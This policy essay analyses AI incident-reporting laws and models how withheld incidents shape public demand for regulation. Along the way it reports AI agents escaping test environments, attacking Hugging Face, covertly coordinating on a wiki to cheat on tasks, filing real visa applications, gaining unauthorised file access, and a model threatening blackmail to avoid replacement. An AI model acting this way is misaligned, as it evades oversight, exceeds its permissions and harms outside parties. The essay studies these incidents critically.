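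Only the securities rules require companies to tell the public promptly about an incident, and they apply only to listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed, although Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Two general laws can also matter, according to a September explainer by CNA. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers by concealing known dangers. Neither requires companies to disclose what an AI system did in a test.

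California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their incident reports only have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so a journalist can't demand a copy. Officials may share them with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

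The same law does require large developers to publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. Readers can learn from these documents which harms a developer thought possible, but not which incidents later occurred. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, so it addresses false reassurance more directly than withheld information.

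New York shortened California's deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but the insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items as the report's required contents. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the 24-hour rule and the yearly reports, and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes the fines.

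The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the AI Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might then learn from European authorities about an incident at an American company, but the American public would not.

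### Which incidents of 2026 the state laws cover

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused no such harm.

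The fourth category requires no injury, but it applies only if (1) the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, (2) it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and (3) the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The first condition depends on whether using every available route to finish a task counts as deception. The second was probably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills on a set task and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the third is the hardest to meet, because the damage was so far from a catastrophe. They also object that nobody can judge such conditions without the facts a report is supposed to supply.

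Other incidents fit the definition even less well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody was hurt in either case, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests the models were deceiving Anthropic.

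OpenAI's staff saw models escape from a test environment in late May 2026. If California's law had defined incidents broadly enough to cover those escapes, and the 15-day reporting period had started when staff first saw them, state officials would have known by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The public would still have had to wait until OpenAI's statement in August.

### What Washington has asked for

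The federal government began asking for reports in October 2026, after President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The task force followed a voluntary accord in which six technology companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

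After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the task force did not specify how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

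On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for developers. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

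This definition is much wider than California's. The visa applications and the escapes of late May both seem to meet it. It also covers an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. The contractor Irregular blamed such an error for the incidents in its tests, but that wouldn't exclude them. The definition excludes actions that an attacker provoked, for instance by planting hidden instructions.

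Under the last three practices, developers should tell the organisations whose systems an agent compromised, then the government, then the public. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the final step as sharing information publicly when and where required, which adds little as long as hardly any law requires public disclosure. The article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, so a company that ignores them may be held liable in court.

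Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force must send its recommendations to the president within 120 days of its creation, by the start of February 2027.

### Bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had passed committee in the House of Representatives, one of them with incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The main proposals would again inform officials first:

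| Proposal | What developers would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights and dangerous capabilities, within seven days | Department of Commerce, which would tell congressional leaders of the gravest cases within 48 hours |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Major safety incidents | Department of Commerce |
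| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Training details and safety test results, before release | National Security Agency |

The details of the AI Incident Reporting Act come from its sponsor's announcement in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's draft would also require public reports on new models, but it would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in how much it would have to disclose, though its draft would require more than federal law does now.

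Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting and to override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and voters could learn more from public hearings than from a confidential report. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

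### The case for confidential reports

There are good reasons to send reports to officials in confidence. A detailed report may describe a security flaw that others could still exploit. It may also set out what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer observes that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to appear in a lawsuit will write less, or decide that the event didn't qualify. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

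Aviation is the usual model for AI incident reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty. The regulator waives some penalties and in return learns about errors that inspectors would not have seen.

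The comparison with aviation justifies only limited secrecy. NASA publishes the reports with the names removed, and a separate agency investigates accidents in public. NASA's scheme also protects individuals who might lose their licences, whereas the AI laws mostly protect companies' information. AI reports would be harder to anonymise, because so few companies build the most capable models that readers might guess which one a report describes.

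Suppose 100 AI incidents occur in a year. If every report is published, officials and the public both learn of 30 incidents. If reports are kept confidential, officials learn of 80 and the public learns of none. A technocratic government would probably make better regulations with the 80 reports, but a populist government follows its citizens, who would not know about the incidents.

Publishing anonymous accounts of all 80 would avoid much of this conflict. Voters deciding whether an industry needs a rule have to know how often its systems fail and how badly, but they don't need the companies' names. The yearly summaries in California and New York could provide this information if they are detailed enough, but under the present definition they may cover few incidents.

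### When companies choose not to look

The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that companies may choose not to look if they must reveal what they find. Keeping the disclosures confidential does not solve this problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1994 for sellers who can investigate their goods before a sale.

Suppose again that the harm from a company's gas is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the town estimates it at 0.5 until it learns more. Each 0.1 of perceived harm leads to stricter rules that cost the company $100,000. Measuring the gas costs $50,000.

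If the company may keep its result secret, measuring is profitable. Half of the time the result is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and publishing it saves the company $250,000 on average. The other half of the time the company says nothing, and a naive town still assumes 0.5. Across both cases, the average saving is $125,000, which leaves $75,000 after the cost of measuring.

If the company must publish whatever it finds, a bad result costs it $250,000 on average, as much as a good one saves. The two cancel out, so the company doesn't measure, because on average it would just lose the $50,000 that measuring costs.

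| Rule | Does the company measure? | What a naive town hears | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish if you want to | Yes | Results below 0.5 | $75,000 |
| Publish whatever you find | No | Nothing | $0 |
| Measure and publish | Yes | Every result | −$50,000 |

The second rule does even more damage in a fully sceptical town. Without a duty to publish, unravelling leads every company in this example to measure its gas and publish the result. Once the duty exists and companies obey it, a company is silent only if it hasn't measured. The town then has no reason to think worse of a silent company, so the companies stop measuring.

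Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell applied the argument to dangerous products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). For any given amount of information, buyers are better off if companies must disclose it. But companies gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves, and this can outweigh the benefit of disclosure. In their model, this trade-off disappears if companies must pay for all the harm they cause, because hiding a risk then no longer saves them money. Clayton's remark about AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", suggests such a rule, but it is not a law.

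The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that American environmental law is flawed because the companies best placed to study the harm from their products and emissions have little reason to do so. Research costs money and may lead to lawsuits and regulation. Companies can also benefit from ignorance when the government has to show harm before it can act.

AI developers must test their models to learn what they can do, but they can choose how closely to examine what happened during a test. The model's false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic detected it only in late September. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was avoiding the discovery, but California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that searches its records less thoroughly has less to report. The law has a similar gap for models in internal use. Large developers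 must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, and a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law limits this gap by requiring developers to describe how they assess such risks and to follow that description, though they write it themselves.

A duty to look for risks removes the choice of whether to look, as in the last row of the table. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments for this reason. Anthropic's draft bill would require tests and regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before its release, which could be extended by another 30. The act's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said outside testing organisations lack the capacity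 and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Tests before release would have missed much of what happened in 2026, because the escapes occurred during training and testing. To find such events, an evaluator needs records of what the agents did. The federal practices include monitoring agents and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, which would make it harder for developers to remain ignorant, but they are voluntary. A company can also run only the tests a rule lists, and no list will include a test for a failure that nobody has thought of.

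### Employees who speak up

Employees can also make it harder for a company to stay silent, because some of them know what it has found. Even without disclosing the findings, an employee who reveals that a study exists removes the doubt about its existence that lets the company hide a bad result.

California forbids developers to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting certain dangers or violations of the law, or to use a contract to prevent such a report. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

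The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on the problem, but not reports to a newspaper. The law also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Catastrophic risk has the same high threshold as in the reporting rules, so an employee who had seen the escapes of late May might have struggled to show that the escapes posed such a risk. A better argument would have been that OpenAI had not followed its published safety framework, because that breaks the law even if nobody is hurt.

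## What the models predict if AI incidents are withheld

As long as most incident reports go to officials in confidence, citizens can judge AI developers only by the incidents that become public. Nobody has tested the models of withholding on AI incidents, so any prediction about AI is an inference from other settings. An example with invented numbers can show how withholding might mislead people, but not how much it does.

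### Counting incidents when some are missing

Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful developers have 2 incidents a year on average and careless ones have 10. This year the public sees 2 incidents. Whether this suggests that the developer is careful depends on how many incidents it withheld.

Incidents that occur independently at a steady rate follow a *Poisson distribution*. If the average is μ (mu) per year, the chance of exactly 2 in a year is:

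P(2) = μ² × e^(−μ) ÷ 2

If the developer publishes each incident with the same probability, the published incidents also follow a Poisson distribution, with a lower average. A careless developer that withholds 80 percent of its incidents therefore publishes 2 a year on average, and a careful one that does the same publishes 0.4.

Readers who think that every incident is public use an average of 2 incidents for a careful developer and 10 for a careless one. The chance of seeing 2 incidents is then 2² × e^(−2) ÷ 2, or 27.1 percent, if the developer is careful, and 10² × e^(−10) ÷ 2, or 0.2 percent, if it is careless. Since the two kinds were equally likely at the start, by Bayes' rule the chance that the developer is careless is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 27.1), or about 1 percent. Readers who know that the developer withholds 80 percent of incidents do the same calculation with averages of 0.4 and 2. Readers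 who think the two reporting rates are equally likely take the average of the chances in the first two rows.

| What readers believe | Chance of seeing 2 incidents if the developer is careful | Chance of seeing 2 incidents if it is careless | Resulting chance that it is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident is public | 27.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 20% of incidents are public | 5.4% | 27.1% | 83% |
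| Either, with equal probability | 16.2% | 13.6% | 46% |

The readers in the last row started at 50 percent, so they have learned almost nothing from the two incidents.

Readers would learn more from other counts, but the problem remains. Suppose they call a developer careless whenever they think this more likely than not. Averaged over all the counts they might see, they are right 96 percent of the time if they know that every incident is published, and 77 percent of the time if they know that only 20 percent are. If the reporting rate is equally likely to be 20 or 100 percent and they don't know which, they are right 75 percent of the time. That is slightly less accurate than when they know the rate is 20 percent, even though developers publish three times as many of their incidents on average (60 percent).

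The share of incidents disclosed is much more uncertain than in this example. The figures in California's lawsuit imply that OpenAI disclosed about a third of the incidents it detected. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) adds that these included failed attempts to get around safeguards, that some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and that most had caused no known real-world harm. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) compared the figure with the six incidents that OpenAI had disclosed ten days earlier. If all the tens of thousands counted as incidents, the public would have seen far fewer than 1 percent of them.

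An incident count also depends on how much people use a system. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by about 70 percent from 2024 to 2025, but that the number of conversations in which users sought support on these subjects tripled, so each one became less likely to be harmful. Similarly, a developer with ten incidents might be as careful as one with two if it runs five times as many agents.

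Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. But the bias changes if developers change what they publish. If a developer's incidents fall from 10 to 5 while the share it publishes rises from 20 to 60 percent, its published incidents increase from 2 to 3. OpenAI adopted a new disclosure procedure in September 2026, so a rise in its published incidents since then is weak evidence that its systems have become less safe.

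### From perceived risk to a rule

How withholding incidents affects policy depends on how demand for regulation responds to perceived risk. Citizens may want a slightly stricter rule each time they become slightly more worried (smooth demand), or they may want no rule until they are sure enough that a developer is careless (threshold demand). The next table shows both cases for a large group of developers, half careful and half careless.

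| Incidents published | What readers assume | Average perceived chance of carelessness | Careless developers that face a rule if the threshold is 60% | Careful developers that face a rule if the threshold is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 50% | 93% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 59% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% or all, equally likely | 31% | 5% | 100% |
| 20% | All | 3% | 2% | Under 1% |

If demand is smooth, average strictness follows the average belief in the third column. When readers know the reporting rate, withholding doesn't lower average strictness, but it makes the rules fit individual developers less well. Naive readers, who assume every incident is published, want almost no regulation. Readers who are unsure of the reporting rate also want less, because the true rate is the lower of the two they considered.

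If readers want a rule for a developer only when their estimate of the chance that it is careless reaches a threshold, withholding incidents changes policy even when readers know the reporting rate. With a threshold of 60 percent, 41 percent of careless developers avoid a rule, compared with 7 percent under full publication. With a threshold of 10 percent, withholding instead increases demand for rules. Readers who know that most incidents are missing put the chance of carelessness at 17 percent even for a developer that has published none, so they want rules for every developer.

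In the majority-voting model in *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), policy changes only when support crosses one half. A ruling elite that can pay to shift opinion shifts it just far enough to cross that threshold, and doesn't try if the shift needed is too large. About two thirds of Americans already say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Withholding incidents would have to lower that share by more than 15 points to remove the majority, and no message in the experiments on AI had an effect nearly that large. Withholding could more plausibly stop a majority from forming behind a particular rule, or keep AI from becoming an issue that decides how people vote.

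### Why an open developer can look careless

A careful developer that publishes both of its incidents looks the same as a careless one that publishes two of its ten. If the careless one publishes nothing, it can look much better because, as in Dye's model, readers can't tell a developer that hides its incidents from one that had none. Suppose readers know that the industry publishes about 20 percent of its incidents but not how that share varies between developers. They would put the chance of carelessness at 83 percent for the careful developer and 17 percent for the careless one that published nothing.

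The careful developer then has a reason to stop publishing. It also has less reason to be careful, because reducing incidents from ten to two takes engineers and time, while publishing only two of ten takes almost no effort and looks the same to readers. An auditor whom readers trust could remove the penalty by confirming that the developer had only two incidents, which would lower readers' estimate of the chance that it is careless from 83 to 1 percent. Careful developers should therefore want audits, and careless ones should resist them.

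Anthropic's experience in May 2025 suggests that the penalty exists. When it released Claude Opus 4, it published a 120-page safety report. In one test, set at a fictional company, the model faced replacement and frequently threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Headlines focused on the blackmail, and some people on social media said the results would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* said that other companies might disclose less to avoid the same reaction. It mentions that Google had published a safety document weeks late and that OpenAI had released a model without one, but the backlash can't have caused either, because both happened before it.

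The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that papers by Chinese developers in 2026 describe agents cheating and trying to break out of tests, much as American agents have. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai removed a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Anyone who compared public records would probably overestimate the danger of American systems relative to Chinese ones.

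Regulation can increase the penalty for reporting an incident. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor, who warns that companies may hide problems if they expect a report to bring automatic punishment or a shutdown. This supports punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. It doesn't show that reporting should be voluntary, because companies would still face a penalty from public opinion for disclosing incidents.

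### When outsiders find a withheld incident

From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone could edit. They used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on their tasks. In *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, Stan (2026) recounts that two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

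OpenAI officials had known about the "wiki incident" for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

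Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company gave a different reason for its silence. OpenAI said it had treated such behaviour mainly as a research question, to discuss in technical documents about its models, and had considered this case similar to others it had already shared. It also pointed out that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Stan describes the pattern as publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. Even if OpenAI did not mean to keep the public calm, someone who judges a developer by its published incidents would be misled.

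When a withheld incident is exposed, readers learn of one more incident and also that others may be missing. In the example, a reader who thought every incident was public moves from 1 to 4 percent after learning of a third. A reader who concludes that the developer withholds 80 percent of incidents moves to 83 percent based on the original two alone. Most of the change therefore comes from what readers learn about the reporting rate.

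This makes exposure a poor deterrent for the developers that most need one. A careless developer that is caught hiding incidents still looks slightly better than if it had published all ten, because publishing them would have convinced readers almost completely that it was careless. A careful developer that hides one incident out of three risks far more, because if it had been honest, readers would have seen only a 4 percent chance that it was careless. Exposure will deter careless developers only if it has other consequences, such as fines or lost customers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, suggests that companies also fear their own staff will conclude the company is in the wrong and leave, which may matter a great deal.

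More searching would also help. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding each withheld incident, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of eight becomes public (1 − 0.9⁸). But somebody has to pay for it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), a game-theoretic model, has media outlets investigate developers and pass the cost on to users, who can then refuse an unsafe product. Real users may prefer to let others pay, as the factory's neighbours do with an independent test. Outsiders also can't search a developer's internal network, whereas anyone who looked could see the edits to the German wiki.

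The exposure brought demands for stricter rules. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover such events. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that disclosure could no longer be left to the companies. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. He promised hearings if Democrats won the House.

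Governments reacted similarly to another delay. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Singapore and other countries then asked developers to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI conceded that it should have been much faster and said it supported laws requiring incident reporting, with governments setting the deadlines.

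These reactions don't show that concealment raises demand more than the incident alone would have. Several of the people who called for rules already wanted them. Prompt disclosure can also lead to legislation. Two days after OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced two bills, according to Buie-Moltz. One cited the attack, and the other, the FRONTIER Act, built on a draft from June.

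### When withholding would lower demand

Withholding AI incidents should lower the demand for regulation if the withheld incidents are worse than people imagine, if people don't account for them, and if support for a rule depends on how dangerous people think AI systems are. The laboratory experiments on silence make it plausible that people don't account for withheld incidents. The evidence that support depends on perceived danger is weaker, because the experiments on AI messages changed beliefs much more than they changed support for particular rules.

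Withholding incidents should have little effect if people know roughly how much is missing and demand for regulation changes smoothly with perceived harm, or if support is already far above or below the level at which policy changes. It could raise demand if people imagine something worse than the truth. Most of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation seem to have been harmless. A full list might reassure someone who has heard only about the attack on Hugging Face and assumes the rest were similar.

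Later exposure of withheld incidents should raise demand for regulation if people had believed the record was complete, if they think the company withheld the incidents deliberately, and if the issue is still open. The effect should be smaller if they already distrusted the company, because they would learn little about what share of incidents it reports. Exposure may also come too late to change the rule if lawmakers have already settled on a lenient one.

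AI Central's commentary *Profitable Panic* argues nearly the opposite, that news coverage exaggerates the risk and AI companies benefit from the alarm. It compares incidents to plane crashes, which dominate the news because they are rare, while nobody reports the many times AI systems work properly. This is a fair criticism of raw incident counts, and it supports publishing usage figures alongside incidents. The claim that companies benefit from alarm is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's silence about the wiki. A company may benefit from talk about how powerful AI is becoming but still be hurt by evidence that it can't control its own systems.

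OpenAI's new disclosure policy is better evidence against the idea that developers only want to keep the public calm. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the company will disclose incidents even if they harmed nobody. OpenAI also said that the industry couldn't responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and that decisions about the pace of AI need evidence that outsiders can examine. Those statements seem more likely to increase the demand for regulation than to reduce it.

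But OpenAI announced the policy less than two weeks after Reuters exposed the wiki incident, and the company still decides what to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a case for review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. If reviewers overrule an employee, the employee can appeal to senior leadership but not to anyone outside the company.

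### Data that would test the claim

The most useful missing figure is the reporting rate. OpenAI could provide part of it by publishing how many cases its employees flag, how many of those its reviewers reject, and why. Researchers could also compare the total in California's anonymised yearly summaries, due from 2027, with the number of qualifying incidents already in the news. This would cover only the few incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

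Researchers could also estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two incomplete lists, as ecologists do to count animals and epidemiologists do to count cases of disease. Suppose a developer publishes 30 incidents and outside investigators independently find 20, of which 10 are on the developer's list. The developer published half of the incidents the investigators found, so if it published the same share of all its incidents, the total is about 60. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

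Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want better incident data for a different reason: insurers can't price AI risks without it. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for others, and compare incidents with usage. Insurers could become a powerful group with a financial interest in an accurate count, although they might keep their own data private.

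None of these figures would show how people respond to missing incidents. To test that, researchers could tell all participants in an experiment about the same two incidents and vary only the information about the rest. One group would hear that the list is complete, another that the developer withheld 80 percent of incidents, and a third that nobody knows how many were withheld. A fourth would hear that a journalist uncovered one of the two incidents after the developer kept it quiet. If the first and third groups wanted equally strict rules, people would be treating a list that may be incomplete as if it were complete, and withholding incidents would probably lower demand for regulation. If the fourth group wanted stricter rules than the first, exposing the concealment would increase demand beyond the effect of the incident itself.

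## Where AI risk differs from pollution and tobacco

The models draw on the cases of factories, cigarettes and the climate debate, which AI risk only partly resembles. A difference matters if it changes how much a developer can reduce demand for regulation by keeping an incident quiet.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone with a monitor can sample the air outside a factory. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once its developer releases it, by giving it tasks and recording what it does, but they can't examine a training run or an internal test, because the developer owns the records. Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic (2026) explains that it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, only to a limited set of organisations that defend computer systems. AI developers can therefore withhold information about harms more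 easily than most polluters can, except when an agent breaks into someone else's systems and the victim notices, as Hugging Face did.

Pollution does damage every day, and hospitals record some of it even if the polluter publishes nothing. An AI catastrophe would be rare, so people can learn little from its absence. If the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). Near misses could reveal the danger much sooner. If one serious incident in 50 turned into a catastrophe, a 5 percent annual risk would mean two or three serious incidents a year. A developer that withholds reports of them keeps much of the available evidence from the public.

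However, people disagree about what a near miss means. Suppose two readers each see a 10 percent chance that AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results. One thinks that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face is three times as likely if that danger is real, so the news raises her estimate to 25 percent. The other blames a badly configured test and thinks the incident equally likely either way, so he stays at 10 percent. Withholding news of the incident affects only the first reader's estimate. Unlike the factory's owner, who has measured the harm, the developer may not know which reader is right, because it knows what its agents did but not how likely such behaviour is to end in catastrophe.

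Details of an AI incident could help an attacker, whereas publishing an air reading doesn't help anyone pollute. This gives developers an innocent explanation for staying silent, which weakens unravelling. In the factory example, a fixed downside worth 0.1 of perceived harm left the worst fifth of results unpublished. If the downside instead grows with the harm, from zero for a harmless result to 0.2 for the worst, the average is still 0.1, but the worst 29 percent of results go unpublished. A developer can avoid most of the danger of helping attackers by reporting that an incident happened and how serious it was, without explaining how to repeat it.

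### If the harm comes before the truth

In *Manufacturing Doubt*, the industry stops reassuring people once scientists are nearly certain of the harm. Smokers and their doctors also learned the truth eventually. AI could cause irreversible harm before people learn the truth about its risks.

Suppose that AI poses a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe until a rule removes it, and that the rule arrives as soon as the public recognises the danger. This takes two years on average if developers publish their incidents and ten if they don't. If both events arrive at steady rates, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is:

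annual rate of catastrophe ÷ (annual rate of catastrophe + annual rate of recognition)

This is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 4 percent, with publication and 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17 percent, with withholding. Delaying regulation of the factory by eight years would also kill people, but the town could then stop the gas and protect everyone still healthy. Climate change falls between these cases, since much of the warming will outlast the emissions that caused it.

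The prospect of paying for harm later, as tobacco companies did, is also a weaker reason for AI developers to disclose risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the fear of being sued gives a developer too little reason to reveal the worst risks, where the damage could exceed its assets.

People also can't protect themselves individually from an AI catastrophe, whereas Chinese residents bought masks and air purifiers once they had accurate pollution readings. Citizens worried about a catastrophe can do little with information except support regulation, so they have less reason to look for it than someone deciding whether to buy a mask, and they are less likely to notice what a developer leaves out. But if they do hear about an incident, their concern is more likely to turn into demand for regulation because they can't protect themselves privately instead. Both effects give developers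 more to gain from withholding information. This reasoning fails if people feel so powerless that they ignore the subject whatever developers publish.

### Existing opinion and foreign rivals

A majority of Americans already supports regulation, so withholding information about AI incidents can't do much to prevent one from forming. In Verasight's June poll, 80 percent of American adults supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system. Withholding incidents might still have kept AI from deciding votes, but that had become difficult by the November 2026 midterms. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polls in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. The question named the subject, so the figure probably overstates how many voters had it in mind.

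Public support is also not enough to pass a law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a federal bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can stop or weaken it far more easily than supporters can pass it. A developer that wants no law may gain more by influencing a few senators than by reassuring millions of people.

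The benefits of preventing a catastrophe also cross borders, so a country that acts alone gets only part of them. Suppose a rule costs Americans $40 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States. The rule is worth having for the world but not for Americans alone, even if they know all the facts. Climate policy has the same problem. With AI, opponents of a rule can also argue that it would let a rival country take the lead.

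Companies have cited rivalry with China in support of quite different policies. OpenAI (2025) did so when urging the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, while Anthropic does so to argue for tighter export controls on chips. The argument may not persuade many voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said after the midterms that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. This is one strategist's explanation, and the defeat had many causes.

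| Pollution and tobacco | AI risk | Effect on withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can take measurements | Test records belong to the developer, but victims may notice an intrusion | More effective |
| Damage is continuous | Near misses are disputed evidence about a rare outcome | More effective, but only with people who would take them as a warning |
| Publishing data is safe | Some details could help attackers | More effective, because silence has an innocent explanation |
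| The truth arrives late | A catastrophe could come first | No more effective, but more dangerous |
| People can take some precautions | Nobody can avoid a catastrophe alone | Probably more effective |
| Opinion was often divided | Most people already want rules | Less effective |
| Much of the harm is local | Harm and prevention cross borders | Less necessary, because rivalry offers another argument against rules |
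| Companies want the public calm | Some developers warn the public | Depends on which rules they want |

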